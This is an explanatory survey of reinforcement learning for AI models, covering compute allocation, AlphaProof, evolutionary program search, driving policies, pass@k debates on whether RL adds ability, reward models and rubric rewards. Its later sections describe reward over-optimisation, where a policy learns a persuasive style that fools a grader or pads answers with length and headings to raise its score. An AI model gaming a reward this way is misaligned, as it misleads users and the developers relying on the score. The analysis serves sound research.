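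Experimental evidence also suggests that RL should get a larger share of the computing budget as that budget grows. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples that listed possible continuations before a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it got every move in a puzzle right. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% of the computing budget to 32% as the budget grew. When the budget was small, extra RL did not make up for the weaker starting model that came from less pretraining, but more pretraining brought diminishing returns as the budget grew.

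Longer pretraining also increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computing. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to large ones. But the experiments suggest that it makes sense to give RL a larger share of the computing budget as the budget grows, and that doing so doesn't make pretraining less important.

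### AlphaProof

AlphaProof was first trained to imitate about 100,000 human proofs, then generated some 100 million of its own through reinforcement learning. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks every step.

A network first learns from the human proofs to suggest the next step. A search similar to AlphaZero's then tries different steps, and Lean either rejects each one or returns what is left to prove. When the search completes a proof, the network trains on it and gets better at guiding later searches. An argument with a gap gets no reward, however persuasive it is, which makes Lean a much more reliable verifier than a person reading an essay.

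Lean can check a proof, but it doesn't supply theorems to practise on, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into tens of millions of formal statements. Many translations changed the meaning of the original problem, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. For especially hard problems, it generated variants and trained on those before returning to the original. This is one way around the sampling limit. If the chance of proving a statement directly is close to zero, practice on related but easier statements can raise it enough for AlphaProof to find a proof.

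At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was equivalent to a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems needed up to three days for some solutions, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

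### Search without changing the model

DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) also combine an imitation-trained model with a score, but neither needs to change the model's weights. Both search for a computer program that solves a problem well. The system gives the language model some of the best programs so far, and the model generates a new version. An evaluator then runs the new program and scores it. The system saves good programs in a database and picks examples from it for the next prompt.

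The goal in the cap set problem is to find the largest set of points on a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, the best known set had 496 points until one of FunSearch's programs built a set of 512. The program was short enough for mathematicians to read and learn from. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and can edit longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Genewein and colleagues also mention that it improved circuits in production chips.

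These systems can go well beyond what the model would write in one attempt because they build a solution gradually. The score usually reflects partial progress, so a slightly better program is a useful starting point for the next proposal. If the 50-choice task reported the number of correct choices, a search could fix the wrong ones one at a time and finish within 50 changes.

The drawback is that evolutionary search alone improves the programs in its database but not the language model that writes them. After FunSearch finds a better cap set, its model is no better at mathematics and starts the next problem from the same point. Developers could train the model on the programs that the search finds, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. Like AlphaProof, evolutionary search also depends on an evaluator that can score a very large number of attempts using little compute.

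### Imitation and RL in driving

The combination also works outside language. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested it at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, with more than 100,000 miles of driving data from San Francisco. In this case imitation did not come first. Training alternated between the two methods, with one imitation update for every eight RL updates, to maximise

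(average discounted reward) + λ · (average log-probability of the recorded drivers' actions)

The constant λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward penalised the car only for getting too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road. The car had to learn everything else from the recorded driving, such as how to merge or what to do at a junction, so nobody needed to write a formula for it.

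Lu and colleagues tested the policies in a simulator on ten-second scenes from real traffic. A scene counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. They used a separate model to rank the scenes by how likely they were to end in a collision or near miss. All the policies below trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. "Progress" is the distance the car covered compared with the recorded drive.

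| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from records only | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL together | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the best imitation policy. RL should help most on these scenes because dangerous situations are rare in the recorded driving, and imitation has no explicit penalty for a collision, so it can treat a near miss and a light scrape as almost the same. The car trained with RL alone drove unnaturally and made little progress. In one scene, it slowed down in the middle of a junction and another vehicle hit it from behind.

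Over all scenes, however, the best imitation policy had slightly fewer failures than the combined one, although the difference is within the margin of error. The imitation policy also covered more distance. RL has less to add in ordinary traffic, which is well represented in the records, and the car was not rewarded for making progress. In a further test, adding a small reward for progress made the combined policy cover much more distance without a large increase in failures.

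The simulator probably made the combined policy look somewhat worse than it was. Other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they could not brake or swerve if the car drove differently from the original driver. In a sample of 40 failures for each policy, 15 of the combined policy's failures were collisions of this kind, compared with 6 for the best imitation policy.

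## Whether reinforcement adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can already produce the solution, and RL can make that rare success routine. Researchers disagree about whether RL also leads to solutions that the base model would practically never have written. Imitation gives a model roughly what people have put into text, so if RL only makes the best of that reliable, the model would remain largely limited to human skill. It would perform near its best every time, which can be a large improvement, but it would discover little.

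### Measuring what a model can solve at all

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three attempts contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. The simpler formula with p = 0.2 gives 0.49, and it underestimates pass@k on average.

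Test scores are averages over problems. Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves one in 20% of attempts and the other in 5%. After RL, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k before RL | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 39% | 50% |
| 16 | 77% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |

RL has made the model much better at a single attempt, but the two curves cross at six attempts. The crossing means the model has lost some problems it could previously solve with enough tries. It may also have gained a few new ones, because losses can outweigh gains in the average.

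Lucky guesses make results at large values of k harder to interpret. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing probably helps a base model more than an RL-trained one, because the base model's answers are more varied. It is less of a problem in programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem either, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

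### The base models that overtook their successors

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

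Longer training made the difference larger. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that it had not trained on:

| RL training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Six RL algorithms gave similar results. With each, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so RL was also far from making all the existing ability reliable.

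On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 with enough attempts. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain why the base model overtakes the RL-trained model when both get many attempts, though the AIME sample is tiny.

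Distillation had a different effect from reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested. This makes sense because the teacher supplied solutions that the student would not have found. But the result doesn't show how the strongest model, which has no stronger teacher, could improve.

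RL had no such limit in Go. Yue and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because language has far more possible actions. A language model needs its pretraining to write anything sensible, and text that departs from what it learned there usually earns no reward. AlphaGo Zero also used a search that could select moves other than those its network rated highest, whereas this kind of RL learns only from answers that the model samples without a search.

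### Token limits and lost problems

Some of the reported crossings may be noise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public RL-trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues used. It counted a crossing only if the data showed both a clear gain at few attempts and a clear loss at many. At the usual limits on answer length, one of the nine models narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing nine models at once.

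The length limits distort the comparison because models tend to write longer answers before RL, and an answer cut off before it reaches a conclusion counts as wrong. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the curves did not cross at a limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off 31% of the starting model's answers and 12% of the RL-trained model's. At 32,000 tokens, the limit cut off 6% and 0.4%, and the curves clearly crossed.

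Chen Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. DeepScaleR and another 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL, fell behind their starting model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

The losses came from the 2–3% of the starting model's solvable problems on which the RL-trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The model still failed most of the lost problems when shown up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. But other problems that the starting model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts typically became two to seven times easier. RL therefore did better than the crossing suggests, since most hard problems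 became easier and only a few became practically unsolvable.

Crossings also occur in somewhat larger models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Changes this small could partly be noise.

### Longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that RL needs more time. ProRL (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual and argued that it could then solve problems that its starting model failed even with extensive sampling. Chen Yang's result shows that the trained model could also no longer solve some problems that the starting model could. Both findings can be true, because an average over competition mathematics would not reveal a few new abilities in other kinds of task.

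Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined ProRL's successor and 19 other released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and divided each model's gain in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from completing more answers before the tokens run out. "Reliability" is the gain from being right more often in completed answers. "Reach" comes from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus those that only the starting model solved. On physics problems, at the answer length that each model had trained with, the average gains were:

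| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 16 whose starting model nearly always finished | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |

Reach averaged only 0.3 points across the 20 models and was at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Even these gains may be partly luck, since a model that fails a problem eight times may still be able to solve it. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as gains after Shan Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

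This is the broadest evidence that current RL mostly improves reliability. However, all 20 models started from versions that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so RL may have had less to add. They had also trained mainly on mathematics, and for most of them physics made up at most about 1% of the data.

### When reliable steps add up to a new ability

The distinction between reliability and ability is less clear for problems with many steps. As in the 50-choice task, gains on each step compound over the whole problem. A model whose success rate rises from 30% to 70% on each of five independent steps solves the problem in 17% of attempts instead of 0.24%. Even if RL taught the model no new steps, the model can now solve a problem that it practically could not solve before.

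In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL adds ability or makes existing ability reliable, using made-up algebra that included rules based on Rubik's Cube moves. They trained models with RL only on single-operation problems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The product of the success rates on the individual steps predicted success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse during training because RL maximises the average reward, which can rise even when performance on a few problems falls.

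A model that performs each step more reliably could outperform human experts even if people know every step, since a person who works through hundreds of them is likely to make a mistake. Reliability alone would not give the model an idea that nobody has had. A new idea requires at least a new combination of steps, and other experiments test whether RL can find one.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model functions such as f and g separately, without showing it f(g(x)). RL then taught it to combine them, which it could also do in new settings. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses a similar task with five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. A model can know both operations and still fail when it has to apply one after the other.

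Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may have already learned from its training text to combine functions. In that case, RL only strengthened an existing ability.

### Shortcuts that the base model did not have

To rule this out, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on strings of letters. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They pretrained the model on one rule at a time, then used RL to train it to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format.

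The harder levels needed more steps than would fit into 256 tokens, so the model had to find a shorter way to solve them. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 62.5% of problems at level 1, 18.75% at level 2, 6.25% at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL on the first three levels, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

The model used shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check whether each shortcut was valid. Valid shortcuts that combined successive rule applications became common after about 5,000 training steps, and by about step 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule moves. By the end of training, most of the ones it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model had built up a reusable set.

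Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well. The model improved faster at first but then stopped improving, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. A successful attempt can contain a bad step, which imitation copies along with the good ones. GRPO, the RL algorithm from the previous section, also learns from failures, so it makes a step less likely if the step appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

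Reinforcement still depended on the base model's pretraining. Valid shortcuts developed well only if that pretraining had included sequences of consecutive reductions. In one comparison, pretraining included about as many reductions but fewer in a row, and the model developed far fewer shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with the language model Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first fine-tuned it on single-step simplifications. The fine-tuned model rarely succeeded, even in 1,024 attempts, at four levels of 40 problems each that were too long to solve in single steps. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the respective levels within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. It also used a type of shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

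This is good evidence that RL can build procedures that the starting model would almost never produce. Its scope is limited, because the token limit made these problems hard. With more tokens, the base model might have solved some of them by the long route. The new procedures also compress steps the model already knew, which is easier than finding an approach that requires an unfamiliar step.

### Experiments that found no new strategies

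Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their problems used arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, with made-up names for the numbers. Half gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, a task suited to working forward. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is suited to undoing the operations from last to first.

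The researchers fine-tuned one model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on both. All three then solved about 80% of problems with two to five operations. RL followed, on problems with six to nine operations:

| Solutions shown before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| Forward only | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 50% |
| Both | at least 95% |

When the model had both forward and backward strategies, it learned through RL which one to use for each problem. A model with only one strategy improved on the problems that suited it and made essentially no progress on the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new reasoning patterns emerge. However, the forward-only model had little direct incentive to develop a backward method, because forward reasoning also solved some of the problems it was poorly suited to. Training also lasted at most 1,000 steps, while the shortcuts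 reported by Abdulsalam and colleagues took several thousand to become common.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a model of the same size using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into components people can interpret. A short period of RL mainly strengthened about ten components near the model's output. These were associated with arithmetic symbols, line breaks and answer layout, while components associated with the content of the problems became weaker.

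Du and colleagues then strengthened the same components in the base model without any RL. Its accuracy in the required answer format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% that RL had achieved. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format, so early RL had mostly taught the model to present answers in a way that the grader could read. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that longer training improved the reasoning.

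They also took 29 grade-school problems that a related mathematics model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. RL could improve results on problems this easy without finding anything new, so the result is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

### Three starting points

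Qu argues that these findings conflict less than they seem to, because what RL can do depends on what the model can do beforehand. Two measurements matter. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, which is what this report calls coverage. The other is how well it carries out each necessary step when somebody tells it which step to do next. Together they give three regimes:

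| Regime | Complete solutions | Individual steps | Expected result of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reasonably common | Reliable | Large gain in pass@1, little change at large k |
| Composition-limited | Very rare | Reliable | Gains at both small and large k, if the model finds any complete solution to learn from |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare | Missing or unreliable | Little or no gain until other training supplies the missing steps |

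Du and colleagues' 29 problems and most of the problems in Yue and colleagues' tests belong in the first regime. The experiments with f(g(x)) and the letter strings are mainly composition-limited. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forward-only model lacked a method it needed for half the problems, so it was arguably acquisition-limited on those, although it could solve some of them in a less suitable way. The scheme doesn't explain some results, such as why RL made a model stop solving one AIME problem and master another that had been equally hard.

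Qu tested the scheme with the five-digit strings on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model first learned one or both operations, and some versions then saw 100 or 300 examples that combined them. The problems needed two to four operations, and RL rewarded only a fully correct sequence. Qwen3-1.7B gave these results:

| Training before RL | pass@1 before → after RL | pass@64 before → after RL |
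|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model could perform both operations perfectly but never combined them correctly, so RL had no success to reinforce. After 100 examples, the model produced some correct combinations, and RL then improved pass@64 as well as pass@1. After 300 examples, RL mostly made existing successes more reliable.

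One of the other models, Gemma-3-1B, also solved none of the test problems after learning the two operations separately, yet RL raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. RL worked because, according to the training records, the model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A few successes can be enough to start learning, and a test set of 150 problems can easily miss them.

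Coverage is therefore the better-supported predictor of whether RL will work. Qu accepts that the experiment does not show that adding measurements of individual steps predicts this any better than coverage alone. Measuring steps can also be misleading, because some models that had seen one operation only inside combinations failed when asked to do it alone but still used it correctly in complete solutions.

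Qu cites experiments by Kang and colleagues (2025) in which models with higher accuracy after supervised fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after RL. Pass@k at large k predicted the final result much better than accuracy did. A developer choosing between two models for RL should therefore prefer the one that solves more problems when given many attempts, even if the other solves more in a single attempt.

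### Making unsolved problems learnable

If every attempt at a problem fails, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from it. Developers can then add a few worked solutions, supply part of a solution or start with easier problems.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the first approach on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They let each model attempt every training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They picked ten problems that the model could just about solve and ten that were just out of reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these. They then trained it with RL on a selection of problems that usually included some easier ones. They repeated the process three times.

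Ordinary RL lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the base models, whereas the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. Models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved, so the total number of unsolved cases fell by 188, to 350.

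The size of the gain is uncertain because some of the starting scores look too low. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters solved only 15% of problems at the first attempt on MATH500, a standard mathematics test. The starting models that Shan Yang tested, most of them smaller, were right in at least 85% of their completed answers on the same test. If a token limit cut off many answers in Cai and colleagues' experiment, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit. Using a teacher also makes the method closer to distillation than to pure discovery, although 20 solutions per round is far less data than ordinary distillation uses.

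Partial solutions work by reducing how much the model has to get right. In the five-step example with a 30% success rate per step, a group of eight attempts has a 2% chance of containing a success. If the developer supplies the first three steps, the model only has to complete two, and the chance rises to 53%. Once the model has learned the ending, the developer can supply fewer and fewer steps until the model solves the whole problem alone.

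Such help does not always carry over to new problems. In a small experiment, Shan Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and supplied the missing set-up of each problem in five different ways. The help changed what the model did during training, but Yang could not show any improvement over ordinary RL on new problems. Two released models trained with similar help on mathematics also gained little, at most 1.8 points.

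Easier problems can have the same effect without a teacher. With the letter strings, practice on the first three levels led to success on the next two. Problems of medium difficulty seem to work best. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), small mathematics models learned most from problems that they solved in some, but not nearly all, of eight attempts. Training on easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full data set, which also included hard ones.

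Hard problems can harm training when the model gets one right by luck. In one case from that paper, a model answered 40 to a geometry problem without any reasoning and received the full reward. GRPO gives the only success in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each of two successes, so it reinforces a rare lucky guess especially strongly. A curriculum of hard problems therefore needs either a check on the reasoning or answers that are difficult to guess.

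### What small experiments can show about frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Many ran for a few hundred training steps. The leading companies train much larger models for longer, on unpublished problems, so the percentages above do not measure how much of a frontier model's skill comes from RL.

The synthetic tasks can still show what is possible, because researchers control everything the model has seen. Abdulsalam and colleagues provide a clear case in which RL built a procedure that was practically absent before, and this one case makes it hard to maintain that RL can never add ability. It doesn't show how often this happens in mathematics or programming, where a problem has many possible solutions and nobody can list every step that a model learned from its training text. The tests on released models are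 more relevant to that question, and they mostly showed gains in reliability.

Before RL, larger models probably know more of the necessary steps and occasionally solve harder problems, which would give RL more to reinforce. RL may also need to add new abilities for fewer problems. The models' recent proofs of open problems show that the complete systems can produce results that no person had found, but they don't show how much RL contributed compared with pretraining, search or the number of attempts. The most direct test would be to let the base version of a frontier model attempt the same problems thousands of times, but the companies with the strongest models don't release those versions.

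## Rewards for work that no program can check

RL can take a policy past the best humans only if the reward is still higher for better work than for worse work at that level. In Go, the reward can meet this condition because the rules determine who wins. AlphaGo won the game in which it played move 37, which almost no human would have chosen. A panel of professionals grading each move would probably have given move 37 a low grade, and training on their grades would have made such moves rarer.

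A grader that is usually right may not be good enough. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, and the grader passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 9 correct answers and 99 wrong ones pass, so 92% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the grader's mistakes are random, training can still work, because a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. But suppose the 99 wrong answers share a persuasive style that always passes. Answers in that style then earn 1, which is more than correct answers earn on average, and they are about ten times as common as correct answers, so the policy will learn the style through RL.

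### From a game result to a company strategy

The table puts six kinds of work in rough order of how cheaply and reliably someone can check them.

| Task | How to check the result | Time | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Go | Apply the rules | Under a second | Nothing about who won |
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker such as Lean | Seconds to minutes | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
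| Program | Run unit tests, which compare its output with known results | Seconds to minutes | Bugs in cases that the tests leave out |
| Informal proof | Have experts read it | Hours | A subtle gap |
| Essay | Ask readers and look up the facts | Minutes to days | Errors that readers overlook; readers also disagree about quality |
| Company strategy | Follow it and wait | Years | Whether the result was luck |

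A program can check the work only in the first three rows of the table. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking can take longer than doing the work. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can make a task easier to check and so move it up the table. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and AlphaProof's developers had it write proofs in Lean so that a program could check them.

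According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the score ranks solutions rather than only passing or failing them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly says that for a model to practise a task, it must be able to start again, make many attempts and be rewarded for them.

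Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei says, benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to check. Even when checking is easy, RL also needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. The law is still a good guide to where RL worked first. The tasks in the lower half of the table have no verifier, so developers need a substitute.

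### Models of human preference

The most established substitute is a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same question, each with a label for the preferred one. The network gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to the labels using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

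If answer A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88%. After training, the network can score any number of new answers, and RL uses those scores as the reward.

People only have to compare answers to train a reward model, so it can in principle teach a policy to write better answers than they could. But the reward model learns whatever predicts their choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to pick up raters' biases and superficial features such as length and formatting. A policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers with more headings.

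### Why quality rises and then falls

Training against a reward model usually improves the answers at first. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy for a proxy's score and used the gold model's score as the true quality of its answers. They tested both RL and best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and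 the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty in the earlier section.) Roughly, α measures how much quality improves at the start, and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for RL. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, best-of-n gives:

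| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from four. The proxy score would still rise with every row, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

Ordinary noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better in quality. The gain is smaller than the score implies, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall as the score rises, the proxy's errors must follow a different pattern, for instance by growing among the unusual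 answers that heavy optimisation finds.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty was no better than stopping early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula fits methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation in those methods, and may have made it worse.

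Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treat the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The data can therefore support a gain of at most about σ√(2 log 2M). A policy with a KL divergence of at most K from the starting model can gain at most σ√(2K), so the lower of the two limits applies.

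Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the first limit from about 3.9σ to about 5.4σ, or by only 38%. The formulas also suggest that K, which sets how far to train, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M and 57% for a straight line in M. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The theory treats answers as unrelated, whereas a real reward model can generalize from one answer to another. The experiments used a model in place of human judges, and selected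 or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Rubrics scored by a model

A single overall score doesn't show why an answer is good. A rubric splits the judgement into criteria written for the particular question, and a language model checks each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, usually with the help of a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. The reward was the total weight of the criteria the answer met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

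For a question about chest pain, a rubric might require the answer to recommend emergency care (weight 1.0), ask how long the pain has lasted (0.7), use plain language (0.3) and avoid suggesting a drug dose (0.9). An answer that does everything except ask about duration scores 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. A rubric with a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", gives the same right-or-wrong reward used in mathematics.

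Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In the version that did best, the judge saw the whole rubric but gave one score from 1 to 10. These are the results on 1,000 held-out conversations:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge scores the answer directly | 23.9% |
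| RL, judge compares it with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| RL, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics beat direct scoring, but much of the improvement came from the reference answer. Rubrics without a reference answer were only 0.3 points ahead of comparison with a reference. HealthBench also uses rubrics to score answers, which gives rubric training an advantage. In a separate comparison, rubrics raised accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% relative to direct scoring, and style is unlikely to explain that gain.

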